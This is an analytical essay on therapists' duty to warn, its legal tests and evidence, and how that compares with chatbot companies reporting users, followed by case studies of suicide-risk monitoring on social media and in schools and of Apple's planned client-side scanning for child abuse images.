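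Some courts widened the duty. Utah's highest court held therapists liable for threats they should have known about, although the state's statute covered only known threats. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's highest court let a jury consider a claim against a psychiatrist whose patient had killed a former girlfriend and her son, even though the patient had not told the psychiatrist that he meant to harm them.

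A 2013 New York law requires mental health professionals to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others, so the state can check whether they are allowed to have guns. By October 2014, the resulting list had about 34,500 people, fewer than 300 of whom had a gun permit, according to The New York Times. Clark had expected professionals to protect themselves by reporting whenever they were in doubt, and the size of the list suggests many did.

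Yet therapists seldom lose in court. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 appeals decided between 1985 and 2006. Professionals won 46, plaintiffs won six, and 17 went back to the trial courts. These figures leave out settlements, which may include the cases where therapists behaved worst, but they suggest that therapists have much less to fear from making a wrong judgment than many believe.

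### The Canadian test and the American privacy rule

Canada's leading case is the Supreme Court's *Jones v. Smith* (1999), better known as *Smith v. Jones*. Both names are pseudonyms. Jones was charged with aggravated sexual assault on a prostitute in Vancouver, and his lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, Dr. Smith, to help prepare the defence. The lawyer told Jones that nothing he said could be disclosed without his consent. According to Renke's *Secrets and Lives*, Jones then described in detail how he had planned to kill the woman and said she was to be a "trial run" for killing others.

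Smith told the lawyer that Jones was likely to act on his fantasies unless he got treatment. When Smith learned months later that the sentencing judge would not hear this, he asked a court for permission to disclose it. The Supreme Court allowed him to, by six votes to three. It held that even the privilege between lawyer and client, which is among the strongest in law, gives way to a danger that is clear, serious and imminent. Judges must ask three questions:

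- Is there a clear risk to an identifiable person or group?
- Is the risk one of serious bodily harm or death?
- Is the danger imminent?

Jones had not named a future victim, but the court could identify prostitutes in one part of Vancouver as the group at risk. A threat against everyone in a city might be too vague to justify disclosure, though Renke points out that vagueness would be a poor reason for silence if the client had biological weapons.

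The test's weakest part is the word "imminent". According to Renke, the court wanted "a sense of urgency" but accepted that a danger some years away could count if it was serious and definite enough. He criticizes the court for confusing how soon the harm may come with how likely and how grave it is. OpenAI's use of "imminent" for the Tumbler Ridge account has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues found that American clinicians' definitions range from a few days to several months, and cite advice to look instead at whether the patient has the means and history to carry out the threat.

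In the United States, HIPAA's privacy rule also applies. One of its safety exceptions, 45 CFR § 164.512(j), lets a healthcare provider disclose information if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public.

| | *Tarasoff* | *Smith v. Jones* | HIPAA, paragraph (j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the professional act? | Yes | The court did not decide | No, but may disclose |
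| Who is in danger? | A foreseeable victim | An identifiable person or group | Any person, or the public |
| Must the danger be imminent? | Not stated | Yes, loosely defined | Yes |
| Who may learn of it? | The victim, the police or others who can help | In this case, police and prosecutors | Anyone reasonably able to reduce the threat |
| How much may they learn? | What is needed to avert the danger | What shows the danger | What is needed to reduce the threat |

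A therapist in Ohio must follow both Ohio's duty and HIPAA, which allows disclosures that state law requires. The law firm Wise Health Law notes that Canada's Supreme Court expressly declined to say whether a professional has to disclose. The trial judge had ordered Smith, the psychiatrist, to disclose, because the judge could think of no good reason for a psychiatrist to stay silent after finding an imminent danger to life. The appeal court changed the order so that Smith was allowed, but not required, to disclose.

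HIPAA treats past violence differently from future violence. Paragraph (j) lets a provider help the police catch a patient who has admitted taking part in a violent crime, but not if the patient admitted it in therapy or while asking for therapy. People can therefore seek help for what they have done without that paragraph allowing their therapist to turn them in. Chatbot companies could adopt a similar rule and report a user's confession only if it also suggests that someone is in danger now.

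### Child abuse and suicide

A therapist needs much weaker evidence to report child abuse. HIPAA allows therapists to report it to the designated authority even without an imminent threat, and state laws require these reports. In California, therapists must phone in any reasonable suspicion as soon as they can and send a written report within 36 hours. Failing to report is a crime.

This lower threshold makes sense because a child often cannot leave home or ask for help, and because abuse tends to continue. Reports also go to agencies that can investigate a family without first arresting someone. But the duty to report may deter people from seeking help to stop themselves from abusing a child. The Dunkelfeld project, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, has offered confidential treatment to people sexually attracted to children since 2005. It can offer confidentiality because German law does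 not require therapists to report past abuse.

HIPAA also requires a provider who reports the abuse of an adult to tell the victim promptly, unless the provider believes this would put the victim at risk. If someone else makes decisions for the victim, the provider need not tell that person if the provider believes that person is the abuser. OpenAI lists no such exception for its alerts to parents.

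*Tarasoff* does not cover suicide, because the person in danger is the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued their daughter's psychiatrist after she killed herself. A California appeal court declined to require therapists to warn a suicidal patient's relatives. The psychiatrist still owed the daughter careful treatment, which can include trying to prevent her suicide.

Therapists may tell relatives that a patient is at risk of self-harm, even though *Tarasoff* does not require it. *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), says that threats to the patient's own safety count and that the department will not second-guess a professional's good-faith judgment. OpenAI similarly alerts families about self-harm but calls the police only about danger to others. Besides alerting families or calling the police, a therapist can see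 the patient again the next morning or arrange a hospital bed.

### Did the duty silence patients?

Early evidence for Clark's prediction came from therapists. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, cites a 1978 survey in which 25% of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted the duty removed.

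A randomised trial provides better evidence about what people say they would do. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues published an experiment with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in the first, promised confidentiality with stated exceptions in the second, and did not mention confidentiality in the third.

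Among students who heard a promise of confidentiality, with or without exceptions, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The wording also affected whether they would go back to the doctor. 72% said they would after a promise of total secrecy, 62% after a promise with exceptions, and 53% after no promise. Mentioning the exceptions therefore lowered willingness to return by ten percentage points compared with promising total secrecy. Willingness was still nine points higher than with no promise, though chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in 13.

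The students were reacting to a recording, and most had no secret to protect. Even so, the trial suggests that a chatbot company may lose less trust than it fears if it says plainly when someone will read a chat. A company that monitors chats for danger cannot honestly promise total secrecy, so the fairer comparison is with the doctor who said nothing about confidentiality.

Edwards tested whether Clark was right about violence itself. He compared homicide rates in American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws, using death certificates from 1981 to 2003. He controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as unemployment, alcohol taxes, police spending and suicide rates. He found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. In the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2014, he puts the increase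 at 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year, which would be 40 more killings a year in a state of ten million.

Edwards found no similar effect on car theft, larceny or robbery, which should also have risen if the laws had merely coincided with a general crime wave. Still, there are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

The study has no data on what happened in therapy. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, the laws would have had to increase homicides by such people by half to raise total homicides by 5%. Patients who left therapy years earlier, or never started, could account for some of the increase, but the effect would still be huge for a rule that few patients can have known in detail. Therapists often misunderstood the rule too. If a psychologist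 in a state without a duty already behaved as though *Tarasoff* applied, a new law there would have changed little about how they treated patients.

The period is also hard to study because many states adopted their laws in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities at different speeds. Edwards combined two imperfect measures of its spread, drug deaths for the earlier years and federal cocaine arrests from 1993. Later work by the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that models of this type can give misleading results when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time. Edwards's study gives a reason to take Clark's warning seriously, but the 5% is not a settled estimate of the harm from breaking confidentiality. The study also doesn't support the majority's hope that warnings would save lives.

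### What therapists do before they warn

The American Psychological Association's ethics code also protects patients by requiring psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, unless that is not feasible or would be harmful. Patients then know the conditions before they say anything that might lead a therapist to break confidentiality. A chatbot user usually has to look for such conditions in a privacy policy.

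A therapist can question a patient who makes a threat, and Johnson and colleagues recommend asking whether the patient was sincere, has a plan, and has the means to carry it out. They distinguish making a threat from posing one. A furious husband who says he could kill his wife has made a threat, while a man who has bought a gun and is following his former wife poses one even if he never mentions killing her. Classifiers that detect violent language are likely to flag the husband sooner than the man with the gun.

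The therapist should also tell the patient before warning anybody, where that is safe and possible. In an early study of clinical practice, therapists reported that warnings helped or did not affect their relationship with the patient when they had discussed them with the patient first, but damaged it when they had not. These are therapists' own accounts, and they may have chosen to talk first with the calmer patients. Still, telling the patient first has little downside when there is time. OpenAI's Trusted Contact follows a similar order, notifying the user before the friend.

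A therapist who decides to break confidentiality also has to choose how much to reveal. The judges in *Smith v. Jones* disagreed more about this than about whether to disclose. The majority let Smith pass on the parts of Jones's account that showed the danger. The three dissenters would have allowed only Smith's opinion that Jones was dangerous, because Jones's own words could help convict him.

A psychiatrist's opinion carries some weight on its own because he has examined the patient and can answer questions about how he reached it. The opinion of an anonymous reviewer who has read a few pages of text carries much less, which is another reason for a company to send the police the alarming exchange itself.

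Finally, a named therapist is accountable for the decision to break confidentiality. Patients can sue their therapist or complain to the licensing board, and the therapist's notes should show why a warning seemed necessary. When a chatbot company reports a user, the user may never learn which employee made the decision or what training that employee had.

Real therapists often fall short of this. In a 1997 survey cited by Johnson and colleagues, a third of trainee psychiatrists had received no training in assessing and managing the risk of violence. Police may not know what to do with a warning either. In a survey of officers in Michigan and North Carolina in 1998 and 1999, 45% of stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional, but only 24% of officers said their station had a specific policy on warning potential victims.

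### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

British Columbia relies on *Tarasoff* in its lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty. The main legal question is whether a company has a special relationship with its users.

The best argument for a duty comes from the 1976 opinion. The Supreme Court of California wrote that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions about when someone should be liable for harm. It gave the most weight to whether the harm was foreseeable, and left open whether foreseeability might be enough to create a duty without a special relationship. If a company invites people to confide in its chatbot, scans their messages for signs of danger and finds them, a court could reasonably decide that the company has taken on some responsibility for any harm that follows.

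But the same court made that argument harder to win in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), which held that foreseeability and similar policy reasons cannot create a duty to protect by themselves. The defendant must have helped to create the danger or have a special relationship with someone involved. Plaintiffs who rely on *Tarasoff* therefore have to show that using a chatbot resembles being a patient. *Tarasoff* also hurts their case because the campus police had no duty to warn, even though they knew about Poddar and had him in custody, whereas OpenAI can close an account but cannot detain anyone.

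Whatever the courts decide, companies still have to choose a policy, and the comparison with therapy can help them if they account for the differences. The largest is scale. The psychologists in the survey with the 76% error rate said they met a situation that seemed to require a warning about once every two years. If each sees 50 patients a year, that is one such situation a year for every 100 patients. At the same rate, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would produce nine million a year, while OpenAI has recently made referrals at a rate of roughly 800 a year. Most of its users are not seeking treatment, so the true rate of danger among them should be far lower than among patients, and a threshold that suits a therapist's office would produce an enormous number of false alarms at OpenAI.

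Therapists also know things that a transcript leaves out. They can hear whether a patient is joking, remember how he behaved after the last quarrel and sometimes call his wife. But an AI company may have far more of a person's words. Sophie Rottenberg left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, more than a therapist could have heard in weekly one-hour sessions. More text does not always make its meaning clearer, though, since a person who writes at length about murder may be writing a novel.

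A chatbot can also ask, at any hour, whether the user is writing fiction, has a weapon or has thought about a particular person. The answers would often clear up a false alarm before any employee had to read the chat. But if the answers may go to the police, the chatbot is also gathering evidence from someone who may think it is only showing concern. Renke worries that breaking privilege "transforms counsel into cop", and that change could be much harder to notice in a friendly companion chatbot. The chatbot should therefore tell users, before asking such questions, that a person may review their answers.

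Money influences both therapists and chatbot companies. Therapists charge fees and fear lawsuits, as Clark understood, but they can also lose their licence and have a professional duty to the patient. A chatbot company earns more when people keep talking, which discourages it from interrupting them. After a widely reported killing, it also has a strong reason to protect itself by reporting too many people. Neither incentive depends much on whether a particular user is dangerous.

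If legislators want to give these companies a duty, Mosk's version would suit them better than the majority's. A company would have to act once its trained reviewers had concluded that a user posed a serious danger to someone, but courts would not ask what the reviewers should have noticed among billions of messages. Chatbot reviewers have no long-established professional standard that courts could use to judge that. Managers could avoid the narrower duty by discouraging reviewers from reaching a conclusion. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a written decision, with reasons and the name of the person responsible, whenever a company closes an account over violence.

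## Earlier attempts to detect suicide risk on social media and in schools

Since 2014, a British charity, Facebook and thousands of American school districts have used software to look for suicide risk in what people write. Much of the evidence on how such monitoring works in practice comes from these older systems, because chatbot companies have published little about their own results.

### Samaritans Radar

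Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. For Twitter users who signed up, the software checked the public tweets of everyone they followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. When it found some, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend.

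Radar monitored the people its subscribers followed, who had not asked for this and were not told. A day after the launch, it was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*. People with mental health problems used Twitter to support one another, often using the phrases Radar looked for, and critics warned that it would make them censor themselves or leave. Bullies could also subscribe and would get an email when their target was at a low point. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and later closed it for good.

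Samaritans argued in its legal defence that the tweets were public and that it was not the "data controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, rejected both arguments in a letter of 19 December 2014, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. Samaritans had set up Radar, which stored flagged tweets and a count of flags for each person. Some of those tweets probably revealed information about mental health, which the law protected more strictly.

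The ICO accepted that anyone could read the tweets, but it thought that an email from a respected charity would change how people interpreted them, and that some of the writers would not be in distress. It concluded that Radar was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act". Nissenbaum's theory leads to the same result, because the alert added a judgement about the writer's state of mind to a public remark and sent it to someone the writer had not chosen.

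The regulator also doubted that a system with so many false alarms could be fair, citing media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine. That figure is unverified, but Samaritans had little evidence to dispute it because it had tested Radar mostly on people connected with the project. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids Radar's main fault by letting the person at risk choose who gets the alert.

### How Facebook scored posts

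Facebook began using software to find suicidal posts in 2017, after several people had broadcast their suicides on its live video service. Its engineers started with keywords, but these also flagged students complaining that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains that the team made progress by training a classifier on posts that users had reported and Facebook's reviewers had dismissed, which were full of the jokes and exaggerations the software needed to ignore.

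To detect suicide risk, Facebook used one classifier to score a post and another to score the comments beneath it, according to its engineers (Facebook, 2018). Friends who comment "Tell me where you are" are usually more alarmed than those who comment "Call anytime". Another program combined these scores with details such as the hour and the day, since experts regarded the early morning and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts. If the final score was high enough, a reviewer read the post and could show the user helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. In the most serious cases, Facebook could call the local emergency services.

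In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, the health law scholar Mason Marks points out a weakness in this method. Facebook had no medical records, so it could not train its software on actual suicides and used the judgements of users and reviewers instead. If reviewers consistently misread some group of people, the software would learn the same mistake, and Facebook's internal checks might count the resulting errors as successes.

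### What came of Facebook's calls

In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Facebook reported more than 100 police "wellness checks" in about a month. A year later, it cited 3,500 reports to emergency responders over the previous year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That number excluded cases that began with a report from another user.

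These figures count calls and don't measure how many people were saved. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) reports that Facebook said it did not track the outcomes of its calls, for privacy reasons. A spokeswoman gave Marks a different reason, saying that emergency responders usually keep the outcome confidential. Either way, Facebook could have asked police forces for totals without names.

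The Times obtained four police reports. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, two callers had told the police that a man was broadcasting a suicide attempt, but they didn't know where he was. Facebook gave the police his phone's coordinates, and officers got him to a hospital. In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm, and the man was already dead. In Georgia, officers had found a teenager before Facebook called. In Ohio, a woman had posted that she was going home to kill herself. When an officer found her, she denied being suicidal, and he told her she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody.

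Four reports are too few to establish how often the system works, but the Rock Hill case shows how a company can help when an attempt is under way and nobody else knows where the person is. The Ohio case is harder to judge, because people may tell a police officer that they don't intend to kill themselves whether or not that is true.

### Why Facebook left out the European Union

Facebook did not run the system in the European Union, citing data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about health. It has an exception for protecting someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. The exception is hard to apply to someone who is suicidal, because they can often still answer a message. Outside the EU, users could opt out only by not posting or by deleting their accounts.

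Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, announced a partial version of the software for the EU. It could make a post about suicide harder to find, and could delete the post if it was very likely to break the rules, but could not send it to a human reviewer. This kept reviewers from reading the post, but it also meant that the software might delete a plea for help before a friend had seen it. Britain allowed human review in April 2022, after discussions with its health department and the ICO, while talks with Facebook's lead EU regulator continued.

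The company, now called Meta, still describes a system of detection, review and calls to emergency services in *Suicide prevention*, but gives no figures there for calls or outcomes. Meta's Instagram also notifies parents who use its supervision feature if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. OpenAI, in contrast to Meta, has said it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police.

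### What school software reads

School monitoring covers writing that students didn't mean to publish. Gaggle, an American company, scans what students write and search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. Its staff review screenshots of anything the software flags and alert the school if it seems serious. If danger seems imminent, they phone school officials, and may call the police if nobody answers. About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some six million students, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

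Gaggle's competitors include GoGuardian, whose Beacon product focuses on mental health. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on local police to check on students when Beacon raises an alert after hours.

The school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents in response to a records request. One student had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her, another had written in an online diary about homophobic parents, and some documents contained role-play with AI chatbots. Gaggle, the district's monitoring company, had stored screenshots of this material behind links that needed no password. It now requires a login after 72 hours, and says that emergency contacts need quick access before then.

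### False alarms in schools

The Associated Press obtained Gaggle's alerts for Lawrence, Kansas. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The table compares that count with figures from three other districts.

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | Reasons or results |
|---|---|---|---|
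| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds were non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | Reporters found many false alarms |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

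Precision in Lawrence was therefore only a little over one-third, even when every alert that deserved any attention is counted as correct. Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to remove false alarms before a school sees them, so the software alone was presumably less precise. Polk County has more than 100,000 students but far fewer alerts than Vancouver, probably because its count includes only alerts that reached the district's safety officers.

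School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor told reporters that families often don't know about a problem until the school calls. These benefits may be real, but the alerts also sent a photography class to the principal's office over supposed nudity and flagged a student for editing a friend's essay that mentioned "mental health". Current and former students in Lawrence sued the district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2026) reports that a judge later found the district had not acted in good faith over their requests for records. The district has to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) describes the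 main case as continuing.

### An arrest and several outings

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote in a chat on her school account that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell, unable to speak to her parents. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

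Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle can design its alerts to prompt early help, but once a school has read one, state law may require the school to report it to the police. A chatbot company that alerts schools or parents would have just as little control over how they respond.

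Reporters saw writing by Vancouver students, at least six of whom had potentially been outed to school staff as gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another student there had confided in a teacher who promised confidentiality, and neither knew that the school was testing Gaggle. Durham stopped using it in 2023.

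Students who know about the software may avoid personal subjects, though a few use it to ask for help. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, told reporters she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A middle school student near Seattle, who may have been a trafficking victim, used Gaggle to communicate with staff because the student knew they were reading. Secret monitoring gives students neither privacy nor a way to ask for help, and it leads people like the Durham teacher to make promises they can't keep.

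### Does school monitoring prevent suicide?

In 2023 RAND, an American research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from AI-based monitoring of students for suicide risk. Its report, reissued as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), describes limited understanding of how the programs work. According to K-12 Dive, RAND considered them potentially useful but recommended that districts consult their communities and tell students and parents about the monitoring. One of the researchers, Benjamin Boudreaux, told reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the same as employing one more counsellor.

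GoGuardian claims that counties using Beacon have 26% lower youth suicide rates. It also credits the software with ending student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, which had averaged two a year. Neither claim is strong evidence that Beacon works. Counties that buy it may differ from others in wealth, counselling or population. A district averaging two suicides a year would have none in about one year in seven by chance. Several such years in a row would be stronger evidence, but a district that adopts monitoring after a run of deaths is likely to add other help at the same time.

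### The limits of prediction

Detecting that someone is talking about suicide is different from predicting that they will attempt it. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 17 studies covering 64 models. Most of the models ranked people by risk fairly well, but usually 1% or less of the people they flagged as high-risk died by suicide during the period studied.

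Better software can't remove most of this problem. Marks cites a government estimate that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. Even a program that identified everyone with serious suicidal thoughts and nobody else would have a precision of only about 14% in predicting an attempt that year. The United States has about 45,000 suicides a year, so the program's precision in predicting deaths would be below 0.5%.

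Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 newer machine learning studies, which used more than 35 million medical records. About 6% of the people whom the algorithms classed as high risk later died by suicide. That is better than Belsher's figure, probably in part because many of the studies followed people who were already receiving care for self-harm. The algorithms classed as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm.

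Language models have improved software's ability to read text more than its ability to predict behaviour. They can usually tell a complaint about homework from a plea for help, which Facebook's keywords could not. Christine Lee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, short statements that 340 people had written when seeking online mental health care, and tested whether it could identify the 140 who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan. GPT-4 identified 62% of them, while six experienced clinicians averaged 53%. But only about 60% of the people GPT-4 flagged were in that group, compared with about 70% of those the clinicians flagged.

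Even that precision depended on a sample in which four in ten people had a plan. With the same error rates, GPT-4's precision would fall to about 2% in a population where one person in 100 had a plan. Newer models may well classify the statements more accurately, but the base rates would be the same.

Simpler software can do well at a narrower task. Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) built a system that searched patients' messages to an American telehealth company for signs of a current crisis. In a month of more than 100,000 messages, it caught 98% of those that needed attention, and 66% of the messages it flagged did need attention. The typical wait for a crisis specialist fell from nine hours to about ten minutes. These patients had written to a health service that could answer them, and the software was used only to prioritize messages for staff to read.

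The US Department of Veterans Affairs scans medical records to find the patients at highest risk of suicide, then asks their clinicians to review their care and contact them. John McCarthy and colleagues (2021) found that the programme was associated with more appointments and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but not with fewer deaths. A needless call from a patient's own clinician does little harm, and the clinician already has the patient's records.

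Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous proposed training a separate model for each Facebook user on that person's history to predict suicide risk. *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, a 2019 rebuttal in The Regulatory Review, called this invasive and probably ineffective. A chatbot company that tried it would also have to keep what users wrote long before any crisis.

### Police visits and rescue without consent

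An alert helps only if the response to it helps, and the response is often a police visit. Marks lists several cases in which officers killed someone they had come to check on. In January 2018 a caller told police that John Albers, a high school student, had threatened suicide on a video call. As a minivan came out of the family's garage, an officer fired 13 shots into it and killed Albers. A former Cornell Police worker replies in Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* that such checks made up much of the force's nightly work, that the writer knew of no dangerous escalation, and that some people are alive because of them. A list of shootings and one campus's experience can't establish how often these checks cause harm.

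The evidence about forced hospitalisation is better. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors evaluated for involuntary admission. Some doctors admitted many more people than others, and people were assigned to doctors almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of admission on people whom one doctor would have admitted and another would not. For them, admission roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months. This estimate doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would have admitted, but software is likely to send the police to many borderline cases.

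Forced treatment can also make people less willing to disclose suicidal feelings. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been involuntarily hospitalised, and many said it had affected them this way. The interviews can't show how common this is, but the 72 hospitalisations in Polk County may have had the same effect, which a count of alerts would not include.

American crisis lines disagree about sending help without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline, a helpline run by transgender people, refuses to call emergency services unless the caller agrees. It argues that the police can be dangerous to its callers, and that people who fear a police visit will hide how they feel or not call at all. The national 988 Lifeline defends sending help without consent as a last resort, when someone is at imminent risk and won't cooperate. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined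 491 calls that people at imminent risk made to centres in the network that became 988. Counsellors gained the caller's cooperation in about three-quarters of the calls and sent emergency services without it in about a quarter.

No study seems to have compared deaths among similar callers under the two policies. The best argument for 988's position is that a suicidal crisis often passes. Richard Seiden (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge and found that, in many cases decades later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

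Seiden's evidence and the Pennsylvania study are compatible, because the people on the bridge were about to die and the borderline patients mostly were not. Sending help without consent is much easier to justify for an attempt in progress, as in Rock Hill, than for a high risk score. OpenAI's refusal to call the police about self-harm makes sense when the evidence is a high risk score. But if a user says that an attempt has begun and no contact answers, sending an ambulance would be worth the loss of privacy.

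## Scanning private messages for child abuse images: Apple's plan and the EU's proposal

Software that looks for known child abuse images only has to recognise pictures that investigators have already identified, whereas software that looks for suicide risk has to judge what a person means. Companies have checked pictures this way on their own servers for years, but they can't do so when end-to-end encryption hides the pictures from the server. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Apple announced a system of this kind for photographs in August 2021, and in May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have brought scanning to encrypted messages.

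### How Apple's system would have worked

Apple planned to check only photographs that a user was uploading to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. The system would not have read messages, and anyone who switched iCloud Photos off would have avoided it. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review by Apple (2021) describe the process:

1. Child safety organisations, such as the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied. It encrypts the list and builds it into the iPhone's operating system.
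2. A program called NeuralHash computes a fingerprint for each photograph on its way to iCloud. Resizing a picture, cropping it slightly or removing its colour leaves the fingerprint unchanged.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with the encrypted list without learning the result. It seals the result in a "safety voucher", together with a small copy of the photograph, and uploads the voucher.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photographs only once an account has about 30 of them. Until then Apple can't even count the matches, because the phone mixes in dummy vouchers.
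5. A second, independent fingerprinting program checks the matches again, according to SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained*.
6. A reviewer looks at the small copies. If they show child abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC. The user can appeal.

The blind comparison relies on private set intersection, a method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Apple's version reveals the overlap only if it is larger than a set number, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains. In simplified form, Apple has a secret number α. It converts each listed fingerprint x into a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number afterwards is practically impossible. The phone receives αH(x) for every x,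 along with a fixed point G and αG. For a photograph with fingerprint y, the phone looks up the list entry P at the position that y determines, chooses random numbers β and γ, and computes:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γαG

The phone encrypts the voucher with a key made from S and sends Q to Apple, which multiplies it by α to get βαH(y) + γαG. If the photograph is on the list, P equals αH(y), so Apple's result equals S and Apple can decrypt the voucher. Otherwise the result is a random point that can't decrypt it. The phone performs the same steps either way, so its owner can't use it to test which pictures are on the list.

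Another layer of encryption protects the voucher's contents. Each match gives Apple one share of the key, and Apple can reconstruct the key only when it has enough shares. In Apple's example, any ten shares are enough, but nine reveal nothing about the key.

### Where the one-in-a-trillion figure came from

Apple claimed that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion a year. Its engineers had compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse images with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. About 500,000 pictures of adult pornography produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of one false match per million photographs. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

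Apple chose the threshold to fit that assumption. If false matches occur independently, the chance of getting 30 or more in one library is approximately

λ³⁰ × e^(−λ) ÷ 30!

where λ is the number of photographs multiplied by the error rate. Somebody with 100,000 photographs would have a λ of 0.1, and the chance would be effectively zero. At one error per million, it stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photographs. Apple said it had assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. If the claim was right, a service with a billion accounts would wrongly flag one of them about every thousand years, even before human review.

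The calculation is less reliable for photographs that resemble each other. People often take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and Apple designed NeuralHash to treat such pictures as the same. One false match could therefore count several times unless the system removed duplicates. The figure also covers only accidental matches, and critics worried more about deliberate misuse.

### Forged matches and government orders

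Within days of the announcement, Caudill (2021) suggested that someone could craft innocent pictures to match the list. A developer soon extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and another researcher used it to produce two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one.

To frame someone, an attacker would have had to get about 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library, and then past the second fingerprinting program and a human reviewer. An attacker with that much access to a phone could more easily plant real abuse images, which is a danger under any scanning system.

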